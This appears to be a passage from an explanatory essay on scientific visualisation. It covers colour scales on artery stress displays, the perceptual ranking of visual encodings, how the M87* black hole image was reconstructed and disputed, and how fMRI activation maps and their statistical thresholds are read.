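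The lifelike model was slow partly because students had to keep turning it to see its far side. They also had trouble remembering which regions they had already marked, whereas they could work across the flat diagram as if reading a page. On the lifelike model, they did worse with the left arteries, which have more branches, than with the right, but the extra branches made no significant difference on the flat diagram. These problems come from hidden surfaces and losing one's place rather than from likeness itself. The students' clicks left no visible mark in either display, and Borkin and colleagues suggest that a good way of marking regions would make the lifelike model more effective.

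Shi and colleagues tried making the model more lifelike. They gave 31 people, mostly researchers in the physical and biomedical sciences, much the same task with the red–white–black colours. Participants scored 68.5 per cent on an ordinary monitor, 69.6 per cent on a monitor that added a sense of depth, and 60.2 per cent with a virtual-reality headset. They took about ten seconds longer per artery on the monitor with added depth than on the ordinary one. The ordinary-monitor score is close to the earlier 71 per cent but supports it only loosely, because Shi and colleagues took marks off for wrong answers and their arteries had just two or three low-stress regions each. The comparison between screens is more informative, and it gives no sign that added depth made the stress easier to read.

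The students in the first experiment preferred the flat diagram by 18 to 3, but they did not notice the effect of the colours. Those who used the rainbow scale missed far more regions than those who used the other scale but were about as confident that they had found them all, so a reader's confidence is a poor way to judge a colour scale.

### Five stress values in two colour scales

A sketch of the diagram software by Borkin has a scale from 0 to 10 pascals, the unit of stress. Suppose five spots on an artery wall have stresses of 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10 pascals. The table shows each spot's colour on simplified versions of the two scales, and the colour's lightness from 0 (black) to 100 (white), calculated with a standard formula for screen colours.

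| Stress (Pa) | Rainbow | Lightness | Red–white–black | Lightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Blue | 32 | Red | 53 |
| 2.5 | Cyan | 91 | Pink | 68 |
| 5 | Green | 88 | White | 100 |
| 7.5 | Yellow | 97 | Grey | 54 |
| 10 | Red | 53 | Black | 0 |

Both scales give each value its own colour, so a reader with the key can get the same information from either, as with the orderly and scrambled scales for activations.

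The order is much harder to see in the rainbow. Its lightness goes up, down, up and down again, so a lighter spot may have more stress or less. Equal steps in stress also look unequal. The step from blue to cyan changes the lightness by 59, and the step from cyan to green changes it by only 3. A reader may see a sharp edge where the stress changes gradually and overlook a change of the same size next to it. The hues do not show the order either, because green does not look like more of anything than blue, so the reader has to remember the sequence or keep looking at the legend.

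In the other scale, pink looks like a weaker red and grey like a weaker black, so the reader can see which side of the middle a spot is on and roughly how far from it. Someone looking for low stress only has to look for red. But red and grey are almost equally light, so on a black-and-white photocopy a stress of 0 would look like a stress of 7.5. A plain grey scale would not have this problem.

Readers can see the order of values in a colour scale only if some visible quality, such as lightness, changes steadily with the value. The red–white–black scale meets this condition on each side of white, but the rainbow does not. The students never used a plain dark-to-light scale, however, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of ordered lightness from the benefit of reserving one vivid colour for the dangerous values.

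### Position, length, angle, area and shade

Colour is only one way of showing a number. Cleveland and McGill (1984), in *Graphical Perception*, ranked ten visual judgements by how closely they expected people's readings to match the encoded values:

1. position along a common scale
2. position along scales that are not aligned
3. length, direction and angle
4. area
5. volume and curvature
6. shading and colour saturation

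They left out hue because it has no single order from small to large, which is also the trouble with the rainbow.

The ranking was a hypothesis, based partly on earlier research into perception, and Cleveland and McGill tested parts of it. In one experiment, people looked at two marked bars or bar segments and estimated what percentage the smaller was of the larger. They could compare the positions of the tops if both bars stood on the same baseline, but had to compare lengths if the segments began at different heights. *Generalization of CNNs on Relational Reasoning with Bar Charts* (2025) reports that Cleveland and McGill found position judgements to be 1.4 to 2.5 times more accurate than length judgements and 1.96 times more accurate than angle judgements.

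Later experiments mostly support the top of the list. *An experiment in graphical perception* found that people judged position most accurately, followed by length, then angle and slope, then area. Heer and Bostock (2010), in *Crowdsourcing Graphical Perception*, repeated the bar-chart test online with 50 people per chart. People again judged position more accurately than length, but they judged angle at least as accurately as length. *They Aren't Built For Me* (2025) tested eleven people who read graphics by touch and found the smallest errors for lengths with a common axis and larger errors for area and angle, though this result is tentative because the group was so small.

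The finer distinctions are less certain. In a review cited by *Eye of the Beholder* (2025), Stewart and Best suggested that the evidence supports no more than four ranks. In *Revisiting Channel Effectiveness*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) tested 105 people online with single marks instead of whole charts. People still judged position and length more accurately than lightness and saturation, but they judged the tilt of a line about as accurately as position. When the area of the mark also varied, their accuracy on tilt fell almost to chance. This may explain why people judge angles poorly in pie charts, where a wider slice also has a larger area.

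Lee and colleagues also found a pattern in people's errors about area. If s is a square's true area as a fraction of the largest possible square's, the typical answer was close to s^0.424. People would therefore typically judge a square with a quarter of the full area to have about 0.56 of it (0.25^0.424). Its side is half the full length, which suggests that people judge squares partly by their sides. A designer could correct for this error, but the same kind of correction hardly helped with lightness or saturation.

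Some of colour's disadvantage may come from the set-up. People could measure lengths against the frame around the picture, but for colours they had to remember a reference bar they had seen earlier. The participants' screens also varied.

The order changed when the task was to spot a mark rather than estimate a value. Lee and colleagues showed people 20 marks for a tenth of a second and asked whether one was different. Area did best, with 92 per cent correct. Hue came close behind, 13 points ahead of lightness, and length did only moderately well. So although hue shows quantities poorly, it is good for showing where something is, which fits the students' success at finding red patches on an artery.

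In the artery displays, colour had to represent stress because position already showed where on the wall each value belonged. A line graph of stress against distance along the artery would make the numbers easier to read, but a single line could not show how stress varies around the wall. Because exact values are harder to read from colour, Borkin and colleagues' software gives the number when the user points at a spot.

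*Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (2026) urges researchers to stop running experiments of this kind and to model whole displays as images. The artery study partly supports this complaint. Readers of the model lost a lot of time because some surfaces were hidden and they had to rotate it, and no ranking of separate visual features would have predicted this.

### When doctors need the shape

The new display raised students' accuracy from 39 to 91 per cent when they marked regions on a laptop in a study room. This rise combines the gain from the flat shape with the larger gain from the colours. Harvard SEAS's press release *To diagnose heart disease, visualization experts recommend a simpler approach* (2011) described it as a rise in diagnostic accuracy "in a clinical setting", but the students did not diagnose or treat anyone.

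The task also suited the diagram, because a student can find low-stress regions without knowing how the arteries lie in the chest. A surgeon planning an operation has to know which vessel passes in front of another and from which side to reach a blockage, which the diagram did not show. Borkin and colleagues call the three-dimensional model essential for surgical planning, although they did not test it for that purpose. The doctors they interviewed said that the model's true geometry made it easier to apply what they had learned in the operating room.

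*Visual Exploration of Simulated and Measured Blood Flow* (2012) notes that a flat map of a curved vessel wall cannot preserve all distances and angles, and that people find such a map very hard to relate to the anatomy of a diseased vessel. The paper recommends linking the map to a three-dimensional model, so that selecting a place in one shows it in the other. *CerebroVis* (2019) similarly links an abstract diagram of the brain's arteries to an image of the scan. Clicking an artery in the diagram highlights it on the image, where the user can check a narrowing against the real geometry and plan surgery.

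Flat displays also work better when doctors need to compare many vessels. *Instantaneous Visual Analysis of Blood Flow in Stenoses Using Morphological Similarity* (2024) uses flattened maps because ten or more three-dimensional models are hard to read at a small size and their branches hide one another.

A flat display can even help with planning if it keeps the relations the task depends on. A doctor guiding a catheter, a thin tube, through the arteries needs to know how they branch, how long they are and how sharply they bend. *Untangling Vascular Trees for Surgery and Interventional Radiology* (Houry, Boeken and colleagues, 2025) describes a flat map that preserves all three, and reports that it simplifies the choice of devices before and during a procedure. The students' diagram straightened the bends, which made no difference to finding low stress but would matter a great deal to someone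 steering a catheter.

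## The picture of the black hole M87*

In April 2019, the Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration, an international group of astronomers, published a picture of a blurred orange ring, bright at the bottom and dark in the middle. It shows the surroundings of M87*, a black hole at the centre of the galaxy M87, about 55 million light years away. Light cannot escape from a black hole, but the hot gas around this one gives off radio waves, and the picture shows how strong they are from each direction. People cannot see radio waves, and nobody had made an image of this region before, so the astronomers had no other view of it to compare their picture with.

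### What the telescopes measured

The ring is about 40 microarcseconds across, roughly as wide as an orange on the Moon would look from Earth. A microarcsecond is a millionth of 1/3,600 of a degree. The finest detail a telescope can show is roughly the wavelength divided by the telescope's width. A single dish would have to be 10,700 kilometres wide to show details of 25 microarcseconds at the 1.3-millimetre wavelength the astronomers used. They reached that resolution by combining recordings from dishes up to that distance apart, as they explain in *First M87 Event Horizon Telescope Results. I* (2019).

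Seven telescopes at five sites, in Chile, Mexico, Arizona, Hawaii and Spain, observed M87* on four days in April 2017. Each pair of telescopes measures how well the radio brightness of the sky matches a pattern of parallel stripes. The farther apart the two telescopes are, the narrower the stripes. Astronomers call the result a visibility:

V(u, v) = ∬ I(x, y) e^(−2πi(ux + vy)) dx dy

Here I is the brightness in the direction (x, y), and u and v are the east–west and north–south distances between the two telescopes, as seen from the source and measured in wavelengths. V has an amplitude, which shows how pronounced the stripes are, and a phase, which shows where they lie. With V for every u and v, an astronomer could reverse the formula and calculate the brightness exactly. But five sites make only ten pairs. The Earth's rotation changes u and v for each pair during the night, which provides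 more measurements, but V remains unmeasured for most values of u and v.

A row of four patches of sky shows why the gaps matter. Suppose the patches have brightnesses a, b, c and d, and the telescopes have measured only the total, a + b + c + d = 8, and the difference between the two halves, a + b − c − d = 0. The values 4, 0, 0, 4 fit and look like a slice through a ring, but 0, 4, 4, 0 (a single blob) and 2, 2, 2, 2 (an even glow) also fit. An astronomer who assumes that the sky is smooth will choose the glow. A third measurement with the stripes moved along by one patch, a − b − c + d = 8, would rule out both the blob and the glow. It would still allow 5, −1, 1, 3, but the assumption that brightness can't be negative leaves only the ring.

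The air above each telescope also delays the waves by an unknown amount, which introduces errors into the measured phases. If the errors at three telescopes are e₁, e₂ and e₃, the phases of the three pairs are wrong by e₁ − e₂, e₂ − e₃ and e₃ − e₁. These errors add up to zero, so the sum of the three phases, called a closure phase, is correct.

For M87*, the amplitude falls almost to zero when the telescopes are 3.4 billion wavelengths apart, and again at about 8.3 billion. A thin ring 46 microarcseconds across would produce the first dip. But a disc or a pair of blobs of the right size can produce both, so the astronomers could not infer the shape directly from the amplitudes.

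### Choosing among the images that fit

*First M87 Event Horizon Telescope Results. IV* (2019) describes the two kinds of algorithm the collaboration used to turn visibilities into images. The older kind, CLEAN, starts from a rough image full of false patterns caused by the gaps in the data. It finds the brightest point, subtracts the pattern that such a point would leave, and repeats this many times. The final image consists of the points it found, slightly blurred.

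The second kind, regularised maximum likelihood, works in the other direction. It takes a trial image, calculates what the telescopes would have measured if the sky looked like that, and adjusts the image to make this score as low as possible:

J(I) = Σ α χ²(I) − Σ β S(I)

Each χ² measures how badly the image fits one type of data, and each S measures a quality that the researchers want the image to have, such as smoothness. They choose the weights α and β. If β is too large, the image will be smooth but will not fit the data.

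Researchers must also decide how large an area of sky the image may cover. A small area rules out many unlikely images, but the collaboration warned that the wrong limit can create false structure. Critics later argued that this choice produced the ring.

### What colour, position and blur stand for

The colours in the published picture stand for brightness temperature, the temperature at which an ideal glowing body would emit radio waves of the observed strength. It measures radio brightness rather than the temperature of the gas, because the waves come mainly from electrons moving in magnetic fields. Black stands for low values and yellow for high ones. The collaboration used colour scales designed so that equal steps in value look like equal steps in colour, which avoids the false edges that the rainbow scale produced on the artery wall.

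Positions in the picture stand for directions in the sky, with north at the top and east on the left. To work out physical sizes, a reader also needs the distance to M87*. At 55 million light years, 40 microarcseconds spans about 670 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

The blur shows how much detail the reader can trust. The picture is the average of three images made with different software, each of which the astronomers first blurred to a resolution of 20 microarcseconds. The blurring therefore accounts for part of the ring's thickness in the picture, and the collaboration concluded only that the real ring is at most 20 microarcseconds thick. Some of the sharper images had three bright knots in the lower half of the ring, but the data could neither confirm nor rule them out.

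The black background means that the astronomers recovered no radiation there, not that the space is empty. M87 has a powerful jet of matter that is prominent in radio images at longer wavelengths, but the Event Horizon Telescope could not pick up the jet's faint, extended glow.

### Does the ring look like its target?

The philosopher Letitia Meynell argued in 2013 that conventions may explain how diagrams represent, but not how dense pictures do. Dense pictures, such as photographs and scans, are those in which small differences in shape or shade matter. On her account, a dense picture represents in two steps. First, geometrical projection links its lines and coloured areas to the edges and surfaces of a scene. The scene then represents the target because it looks like what people would see if they observed the target directly.

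Sartori (2025), in *Why We Love Pictures (for the Wrong Reasons)*, uses the picture of M87* against both steps. He argues that readers can't tell from a projection alone what has been projected, and that if the second step worked by appearance, people would conclude that the black hole is a reddish-yellow doughnut surrounded by nothing. Readers need an interpretation that turns colours into levels of radiation. Sartori then applies Frigg and Nguyen's DEKI account and identifies several keys. One scales the picture up to the real size, one turns flat positions into positions in space, and one allows for the blur.

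Sartori is right about the colours. An astronomer could print the picture in shades of blue without changing what it represents about M87*. But he goes too far when he says that, once the colours stand for radiation levels, the picture and the target are not visually similar in any meaningful sense. Someone whose eyes were sensitive to these radio waves and sharp enough would see a ring that was brighter in the south. The picture shows the right shape in the wrong colours, as a black-and-white photograph of a bus does. Sartori himself keeps Meynell's geometrical projection, although he counts it as a key rather than a likeness.

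The likeness is limited, though, because the ring has the shape of a pattern of radiation in the sky, not of the black hole. Gravity bends the paths of the waves, so for a black hole that does not spin, the ring should be about 2.6 times as wide as the event horizon, the boundary past which nothing can escape. Someone who mistakes the edge of the dark centre for the edge of the black hole will think the black hole is more than twice as wide as it is.

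Readers can get the same information from a display that doesn't resemble the ring. The collaboration also plotted the brightness with angle around the ring on one axis and distance from the centre on the other, which turns the ring into a horizontal band. Anyone who knows what the axes represent can work out the ring's diameter from the band's height on the plot, and could redraw the ring from the brightness values.

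The picture's spatial layout resembles its target, which makes the picture easy to read. But this is not enough to support Meynell's theory, in which the likeness explains how the picture represents anything at all. The likeness also doesn't show that the ring is real, because a false ring produced by gaps in the data would look just as much like a ring of radiation.

### Four teams that did not talk to each other

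The astronomers worried that they would agree on a wrong image because they all expected it. They therefore split into four teams, which worked on the data for seven weeks without discussing their images or which data looked unreliable. Two teams mainly used CLEAN and two used regularised maximum likelihood.

All four teams produced a ring between 38 and 44 microarcseconds across that was brighter in the south. The rings differed in thickness and in how brightness varied around them. The teams had assumed totals from 0.42 to 0.94 janskys (a unit of radio strength) for the radiation from the small central region, so the size of the ring did not depend on that assumption.

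The four teams worked without seeing each other's results, but they knew the theory. Earlier observations had found radiation from a region about 40 microarcseconds across. A published estimate of the black hole's mass, based on the motion of stars, implied a dark centre about 38 microarcseconds wide, and another, based on the motion of gas, implied about 21. A preference for the 38-microarcsecond value could have influenced all four teams. They also used the same recordings, so they could have agreed even if the recordings contained an error.

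### Testing the software on known shapes

In the second stage, the collaboration replaced the teams' judgement with three automatic procedures, or pipelines, and chose their settings by testing them on sources whose shape it knew. It drew four such sources:

- a ring 44 microarcseconds in diameter
- a crescent of the same diameter
- a disc 70 microarcseconds across
- two blobs 32.3 microarcseconds apart

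The astronomers added a simple jet to each source and calculated what the telescopes would have recorded, including noise and calibration errors. They had chosen the four shapes because all produce dips in amplitude like those of M87*, so the software had to tell the shapes apart to pass the test.

To pass, a combination of settings had to produce images of M87* that fit the real data on all four days. Its images of the known sources also had to match the originals, on average, at least as closely as copies of the originals blurred to the telescope's resolution of about 25 microarcseconds.

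| Pipeline | Method | Combinations tried | Passed | Ring diameter on 11 April (microarcseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIFMAP | CLEAN | 1,008 | 30 | 40.7 ± 2.6 |
| eht-imaging | Regularised maximum likelihood | 37,500 | 1,572 | 41.0 ± 1.4 |
| SMILI | Regularised maximum likelihood | 10,800 | 529 | 42.3 ± 1.6 |

Only 2,131 of the 49,308 combinations passed. The collaboration then took the best one from each pipeline. Over the four days, the median diameter was 40 ± 3 microarcseconds for CLEAN and 41 ± 2 for the other two pipelines.

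Settings chosen partly by using a ring and a crescent might produce a ring from any data. The astronomers checked for this by leaving out one shape at a time and choosing the settings again from the other three. When they left out the disc, all three pipelines still produced a disc from the disc's data.

The known sources also showed how far off each measurement could be. The crescent was 44 microarcseconds across, but the two newer pipelines gave 42 ± 1 and CLEAN gave 40 ± 2. The measured direction of its brightest part was less reliable. The true angle was 150 degrees, but the newer pipelines gave 141 ± 5, so the stated error was too small. On a more realistic image from a physical simulation, CLEAN with the standard blur gave a diameter of 26 ± 20, which is useless as a measurement. These results are a good reason to trust the ring's diameter more than its thickness or the exact position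 of its bright side.

The two stages were not completely separate. CLEAN searches for bright points within a specified area of the image, and the astronomers used the first-stage images as a guide to position this area, though they tried several sizes for it.

They also removed each site from the data in turn. Without Hawaii, the software still produced a ring. Without the Mexican telescope, it produced one with the bright side reversed. Without Chile or Spain, it reconstructed the ring poorly, because those sites provide the long distances needed for the narrowest stripes. The presence of a ring in the image therefore does not depend on any one telescope being well calibrated, but it does depend on the longest distances in the network.

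### A rival image from the same data

Miyoshi, Kato and Makino (2022), in *The jet and resolved features of the central supermassive black hole*, reprocessed the public data and found no ring. Their image has a bright core, a knot about 33 microarcseconds from it, a third feature to the west and a jet. They argue that the ring appeared because no pair of telescopes had measured brightness variations spaced about 40 microarcseconds apart, and because the collaboration had limited its images to a very small area of sky. They report producing similar rings from simulated data of a single point.

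They had other reasons for suspicion. The published picture lacked the well-known jet. The ring's diameter matched the distance between the main peak and the first false peak in the pattern that a single point leaves in the data. The ring was also fainter than they expected. Its brightness temperature was at most 6 billion kelvin, while earlier, less sharp observations had given more than 10 billion. They added that the collaboration had tested how well the software reproduced the chosen shapes, but not what it produced from noise.

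The Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration, in *Imaging Reanalyses of EHT Data*, replied that the critics had misunderstood the data and the methods. It reported that rings appear under a wide range of assumptions, including different image areas, and that the data contain no information about the large jet. It also listed four independent analyses that had recovered the ring with different techniques.

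In one of the collaboration's earlier tests, the pipelines showed two artificial blobs as two blobs rather than a ring. The blobs were 32.3 microarcseconds apart, almost the same as the critics' core and knot, though the critics' image also has a third feature and a different jet. A second test concerns self-calibration, in which astronomers adjust their estimates of the telescopes' errors until the data fit a trial image. This step can leave traces of the trial image in the result, and Miyoshi and colleagues began theirs with a single point. The collaboration made one image using only closure phases and a similar combination of amplitudes, which calibration errors at individual telescopes cannot affect. That image still showed a ring with the same diameter and a brighter southern side.

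The evidence now strongly favours the ring. New observations are a better test than another analysis of the old ones, because if gaps in the 2017 data had created the ring, a different pattern of gaps should have changed it. *The persistent shadow of the supermassive black hole of M 87* (Akiyama, Alberdi and colleagues, 2024) presents new data with different gaps, and the collaboration reports that these data confirm the ring. The critics' follow-up paper, *The jet and resolved features of the central supermassive black hole* (2024), concedes that no independent observation had shown their core, knot and western feature. The critics had argued for these features because they fit the 2017 data better.

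### The images of Sagittarius A* without a ring

In 2022, the collaboration published a similar picture of Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way. It was harder to image than M87* because its brightness can change within tens of minutes, but the telescopes needed about 12 hours to collect the data. The formula for visibilities assumes that the source doesn't change during that time. The astronomers used several methods to allow for the changes and produced a large set of images that fitted the data.

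About 2 per cent of these images had no ring, and the collaboration says it could not completely rule out other shapes. This does not mean there is a 2 per cent chance that the ring is false, because the set of images depends on which settings the researchers chose to try. In the M87* work, too, they warned that their sets of images did not represent probabilities. Still, a reader who sees only the published ring would not know that a few images without one also fitted the data.

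Miyoshi, Kato and Makino (2024), in *The Supermassive Black Hole at the Galactic Center*, argue that this ring is probably inaccurate too, and report an elongated shape instead. In its *Response to An Independent Analysis of EHTC Imaging of Sgr A*, the Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration objects that the critics ignored the changes in brightness, presented a single image and calibrated their data to a point. It also says that the critics calibrated test data to a ring before producing a false ring from them. It adds that it has imaged other galaxies with the same telescopes and found jets rather than rings. This is evidence that the network doesn't turn everything into a ring, but the collaboration's own results leave more doubt about Sagittarius A* than about M87*.

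### Trust and the history of a picture

Since DEKI does not supply a reason to believe the picture of M87*, Sartori looks for one in how the picture was made. Radio waves from M87* caused the recordings, and the recordings led through many steps to the picture. People can trust the picture to the extent that a different source would have produced a different picture. The same is true of litmus paper and thermometers, and Sartori calls all such displays measurement representations. Scientists usually justify a scientific model, by contrast, with theory or by its success, without tracing a causal path from the target to the model.

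Agreement among the four teams was not enough, because software that drew a ring from any data would also have given every team a ring. Sartori cites the philosophers Juliusz Doboszewski and Jamee Elder, who distinguish agreement between methods from sensitivity to the data. The known shapes tested sensitivity to the data, because the software had to produce a disc when the data came from a disc.

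Sartori argues that anyone who wants to judge the picture has to examine how it was produced, but he does not claim that it is accurate. He adds that each further step makes trust harder to justify, and that experts rely on theory when they decide whether a step works. The ring and the critics' image of M87* start from the same radio waves and 2017 recordings, so a causal link to the black hole cannot show which image is right. The images differ because of the later steps, which either side can test on a source whose shape is already known.

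## Brain activation maps: statistics drawn on anatomy

News stories about the brain often include a grey picture of a brain with red and yellow patches. Neuroscientists make these pictures with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in the blood while someone does a task in a scanner. The grey shows anatomy and the colours show the results of statistical tests, so a reader needs a separate key for each. Nothing in the brain glows, even though the patches make it look lit up.

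### From neurons to a coloured patch

Suppose researchers want to find the parts of the brain that respond to faces. They show volunteers photographs of faces for a few seconds, then photographs of houses, and keep alternating. When neurons in one area become more active, more blood flows there, and the ratio of oxygen-rich to oxygen-poor blood changes. A scanner can detect this change because the two kinds of blood have different magnetic properties. The scanner's magnet lines up some of the hydrogen nuclei in the body's water, and a radio pulse tips them so that they wobble together and give off a signal. The signal fades as the wobbles fall out of step, and oxygen-poor blood makes it fade faster.

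The philosopher Adina Roskies points out that the scanner directly measures this fading, not the activity of neurons. She adds in *Are Neuroimages Like Photographs of the Brain?* (2007) that the signal changes three to five seconds after the activity that caused it, and by then the volunteer has often finished the task.

Software divides the scan into small boxes called voxels, a few millimetres across, and runs a separate test on each. A simple version of the test calculates

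t = d / (s / √n),

where d is the average difference between the signal for faces and the signal for houses, s is the standard deviation of that difference across volunteers, and n is the number of volunteers. Suppose there are 16 volunteers. In voxel A, the signal is 1.0 per cent stronger for faces on average, with a standard deviation of 2.0, so t is 1.0 / (2.0 / 4) = 2. In voxel B, it is only 0.4 per cent stronger, but the standard deviation is also 0.4, so t is 4.

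The researchers then choose a threshold for t, here 3.73. A voxel that responded equally to faces and houses would exceed it by chance in about one experiment in a thousand. The software colours voxel B and leaves voxel A grey, although the signal in A changed two and a half times as much. The colours, usually from red to yellow, stand for values of t, so someone who reads them as levels of activity will wrongly rank B above A.

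Finally, the software lays the coloured voxels over a separate anatomical scan. The scan resembles the brain, since its outlines and folds are shaped like those in a slice of brain. The position of each coloured patch also corresponds to a place in the brain. The colours do not resemble the t values they represent, because a t value has no appearance.

The grey areas are also easy to misread, because they include every voxel below the threshold, even those that nearly reached it. Delehanty (2010), in *Why Images?*, cites studies in which such voxels held useful information about the task, and argues that an image can be less informative than the numbers used to make it.

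### Why the map is not a photograph

Roskies assumes that people without training see brain activation maps as photographs of brain activity. She argues that a photograph shares many visible properties with its subject, such as shape and often colour, while brain activity has no visible properties for a map to share. She grants that the map can show where the activity is and how far it extends.

Photographs and brain activation maps both depend on their subjects, so a different subject would usually have produced a different picture. People have a good sense of which differences would not show in a photograph, such as the difference between a person and a clever wax copy. But even experts do not know exactly which different events in the brain would produce the same fMRI map. Neurons that excite their neighbours and neurons that inhibit them both use energy, so both can raise the signal.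 A large change in a few neurons may look the same as a small change in many. A vein can also carry the signal away from the neurons that caused it, so the patch appears in the wrong place.

The third difference is that people can usually interpret a photograph from what is in it, whereas an activation map does not show which two tasks the researchers compared. Suppose a voxel's signal is 10 units for faces, 9.8 for houses and 2 for a blank screen. Subtracting the signal for houses from the signal for faces leaves 0.2, but subtracting the signal for the blank screen leaves 8. The same recording of a person looking at faces can therefore produce a blank area in one map and a bright patch in another. A map averaged over many people, after software has stretched their brains to a common shape, also looks just like a map of one person.

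In later work, Roskies called the amount of interpretation between a picture and its subject "inferential distance". Mößner, in *Visions visualized?*, replies that photographs were once inferentially distant too. When scientists first used photography, they had to test the photographic plates before they could rely on the results. People trust photographs easily because that work has been done, and neuroscientists can do the same work for fMRI.

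This is a good answer to the second difference, and Roskies herself regards fMRI as a valuable scientific tool. The third difference remains, because a reader will still need a caption that names the comparison task, however familiar the scanner becomes. Mößner also suggests that the rules for reading an image define a kind of resemblance, because the image and its object share the relevant property. That works for the position of a patch, but the colours share at most an order with their target, and this is the order of the t values, which can differ from the order of activity.

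Downes (2012), in *How Much Work Do Scientific Images Do?*, uses Roskies's argument against Laura Perini's view that spatial relations in a figure carry its meaning. He thinks brain maps work more like graphs, which present relations between data points. He is right about the colours, but a brain map is closer to a graph drawn on top of a picture, because a place on the map stands for a place in the brain, which is rarely true of a graph.

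Klein (2010), in *Images are not the evidence in neuroimaging*, objects that the colours stand for the results of significance tests. These tests check whether a difference is zero, and in a system as densely connected as the brain, almost any task may have some slight effect almost anywhere. If the difference is a twentieth of the standard deviation, t is 0.2 with 16 volunteers but 5 with 10,000, so a large enough study could colour most of the brain. Klein concludes that the maps are poor evidence about what a region does but useful for choosing where to analyse the data further. Even a large difference would not show that the brain needs the region for the task, just as a unit in a neural network can respond to dogs without affecting the network's answer.

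### Do brain pictures make claims more convincing?

Roskies did not test her assumption about untrained readers. At about the same time, *Seeing is believing* (McCabe and Castel, 2008) tested the related idea that a brain picture makes the text beside it more believable. In the first experiment, 156 students read three invented news articles with faulty reasoning. One claimed that watching television improves mathematical ability because television and arithmetic activate the same part of the brain. Each student saw one article with a brain picture, one with a bar graph of the same result and one with no picture. On a four-point scale, they agreed most that the reasoning made sense when the article had a brain picture.

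A second experiment, with 128 students, compared the brain picture with a colourful contour map of brain activity to check whether people were merely impressed by a complicated image. The brain picture again had the greater effect, but the result was weak. Its t value of 1.85 passes the usual 5 per cent threshold only in a one-sided test. In the third experiment, 108 students read a real BBC article about detecting lies with brain scans, and those who saw a brain picture agreed more with its conclusion. The effect sizes in the three experiments were 0.26, 0.20 and 0.40, which McCabe and Castel described as small to medium.

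Other writers soon cited the study as proof that brain pictures overpower people's judgement. Michael, Newman and colleagues wanted to build on the finding but had trouble reproducing it, as they report in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image* (2013). They repeated the third experiment, which had shown the largest effect, ten times, with 1,971 people in total. In four of the ten, the brain picture slightly lowered agreement. In their results pooled with the original data, the picture raised agreement by 0.07 points on the four-point scale (95 per cent confidence interval 0.00 to 0.14), compared with 0.26 points in the original experiment.

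In *Look Again*, Hook and Farah (2013) ran three experiments with 988 people in all, comparing brain pictures with ordinary photographs and, in two of the experiments, with bar charts. The brain pictures did not make the research seem more credible in any experiment. In the first and smallest, people rated the research as more interesting with a brain picture (78 out of 100) than with a photograph or a chart (70), but this difference disappeared in the two larger experiments.

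Words about the brain may influence people more than pictures of it. In a repeat of an earlier study, Michael and colleagues found that adding irrelevant neuroscience to bad explanations of psychological findings raised readers' satisfaction with them by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale. Hook and Farah cite studies of mock jurors in which expert testimony about the brain was persuasive, but adding pictures did not make it more so.

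The evidence is now strongly against a large effect of brain pictures on belief. It has less bearing on Roskies's argument, because the participants rated articles that already explained the result in words, and nobody asked them what a patch or its colour stood for. People can misread a map as a photograph of activity without finding the article more convincing.

### Sixty false alarms and a dead salmon

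A threshold of one in a thousand sounds strict, but software applies it to an enormous number of voxels. Bennett, Baird and colleagues, in *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, give a figure of about 60,000 voxels for the human brain. If none of them responded to the task, chance alone would still put some over the threshold, on average

60,000 × 0.001 = 60.

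If the voxels were independent, the probability of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.999^60,000, which equals 1 to more than 20 decimal places. The Cognitive Neuroscience Society explains that false positives increase in proportion to the number of tests unless researchers correct for them.

In real scans, neighbouring voxels tend to rise and fall together, partly because researchers smooth the data. The average number of false positives is still 60, but they form clumps, which look more like genuine patches than scattered dots would. Some researchers therefore ignored any patch below a minimum size. Bennett and colleagues cite a simulation in which a threshold of 0.005 and a minimum of ten voxels still produced patches from pure noise almost every time.

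To demonstrate the problem, researchers put a dead Atlantic salmon in a scanner, showed it 48 photographs of people in social situations and asked it to work out what emotion each person felt. With a significance threshold of 0.001 and a minimum patch size of three voxels, the analysis found an active patch of 81 cubic millimetres in the salmon's brain cavity and a smaller one in its spinal column.

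The simplest correction divides the acceptable risk by the number of tests. Keeping the chance of any false alarm across 60,000 voxels below 5 per cent requires a threshold of 0.05 / 60,000, or about 0.0000008, for each voxel. This is safe but stricter than necessary when neighbouring voxels are alike, so researchers usually estimate how smooth the data are and adjust the threshold to match. A more lenient method limits the expected share of false results among the coloured voxels. If it allows 5 per cent and the map has 200 coloured voxels, about ten of them may be false, and the reader can't tell which. When Bennett and colleagues applied the two newer methods to the salmon data, the patches disappeared, even at a permitted error rate of 25 per cent.

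All the main software packages already included such corrections, but in the five journals that Bennett and colleagues checked for 2008, only 347 of 490 relevant articles had used one. Scanning a dead fish can show that a threshold lets noise through. It is less useful for testing the corrections, because one scan cannot establish how often they fail, and a dead salmon has no heartbeat or breathing, so it produces simpler noise than a living person.

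### Testing the corrections on people at rest

Anders Eklund, Thomas Nichols and Hans Knutsson (2016), in *Cluster failure*, tested the corrections on scans of 499 healthy people who had lain in the scanner without a task. They made up task timings, divided the people into random groups and used standard software to look for effects of tasks that nobody had done. The correct map was therefore blank, and any patch of activation was a false alarm. They knew the right answer in advance, as the astronomers who imaged M87* did when they used simulated rings and discs.

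Across about three million analyses, methods with a nominal error rate of 5 per cent produced a false patch of activation in up to 70 per cent of cases. The errors came mainly from methods that test whole clumps of voxels. These methods apply a lenient threshold, then keep any clump that is unlikely to be so large by chance. The software calculated the size cutoff using a model in which the similarity between voxels falls off quickly with distance. In real brains it fell off more slowly, so chance produced larger clumps than the model predicted. Voxel-by-voxel corrections kept false positives within the nominal rate.

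The 70 per cent figure was for the worst combinations of settings, so it does not mean that 70 per cent of published maps are false. Resting scans are a good check on how often a method detects an effect that isn't there, but they cannot show how often it misses a real effect or whether researchers have interpreted a real one correctly.

### Seventy teams and one set of scans

Researchers also have to choose how to correct for head movement, how much to smooth the data and which statistical model to fit. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) measured how much such choices matter by giving 70 teams the same scans of 108 people deciding whether to accept gambles. Each team had to say whether the data supported nine hypotheses about activity in particular regions, such as a stronger response to larger gains.

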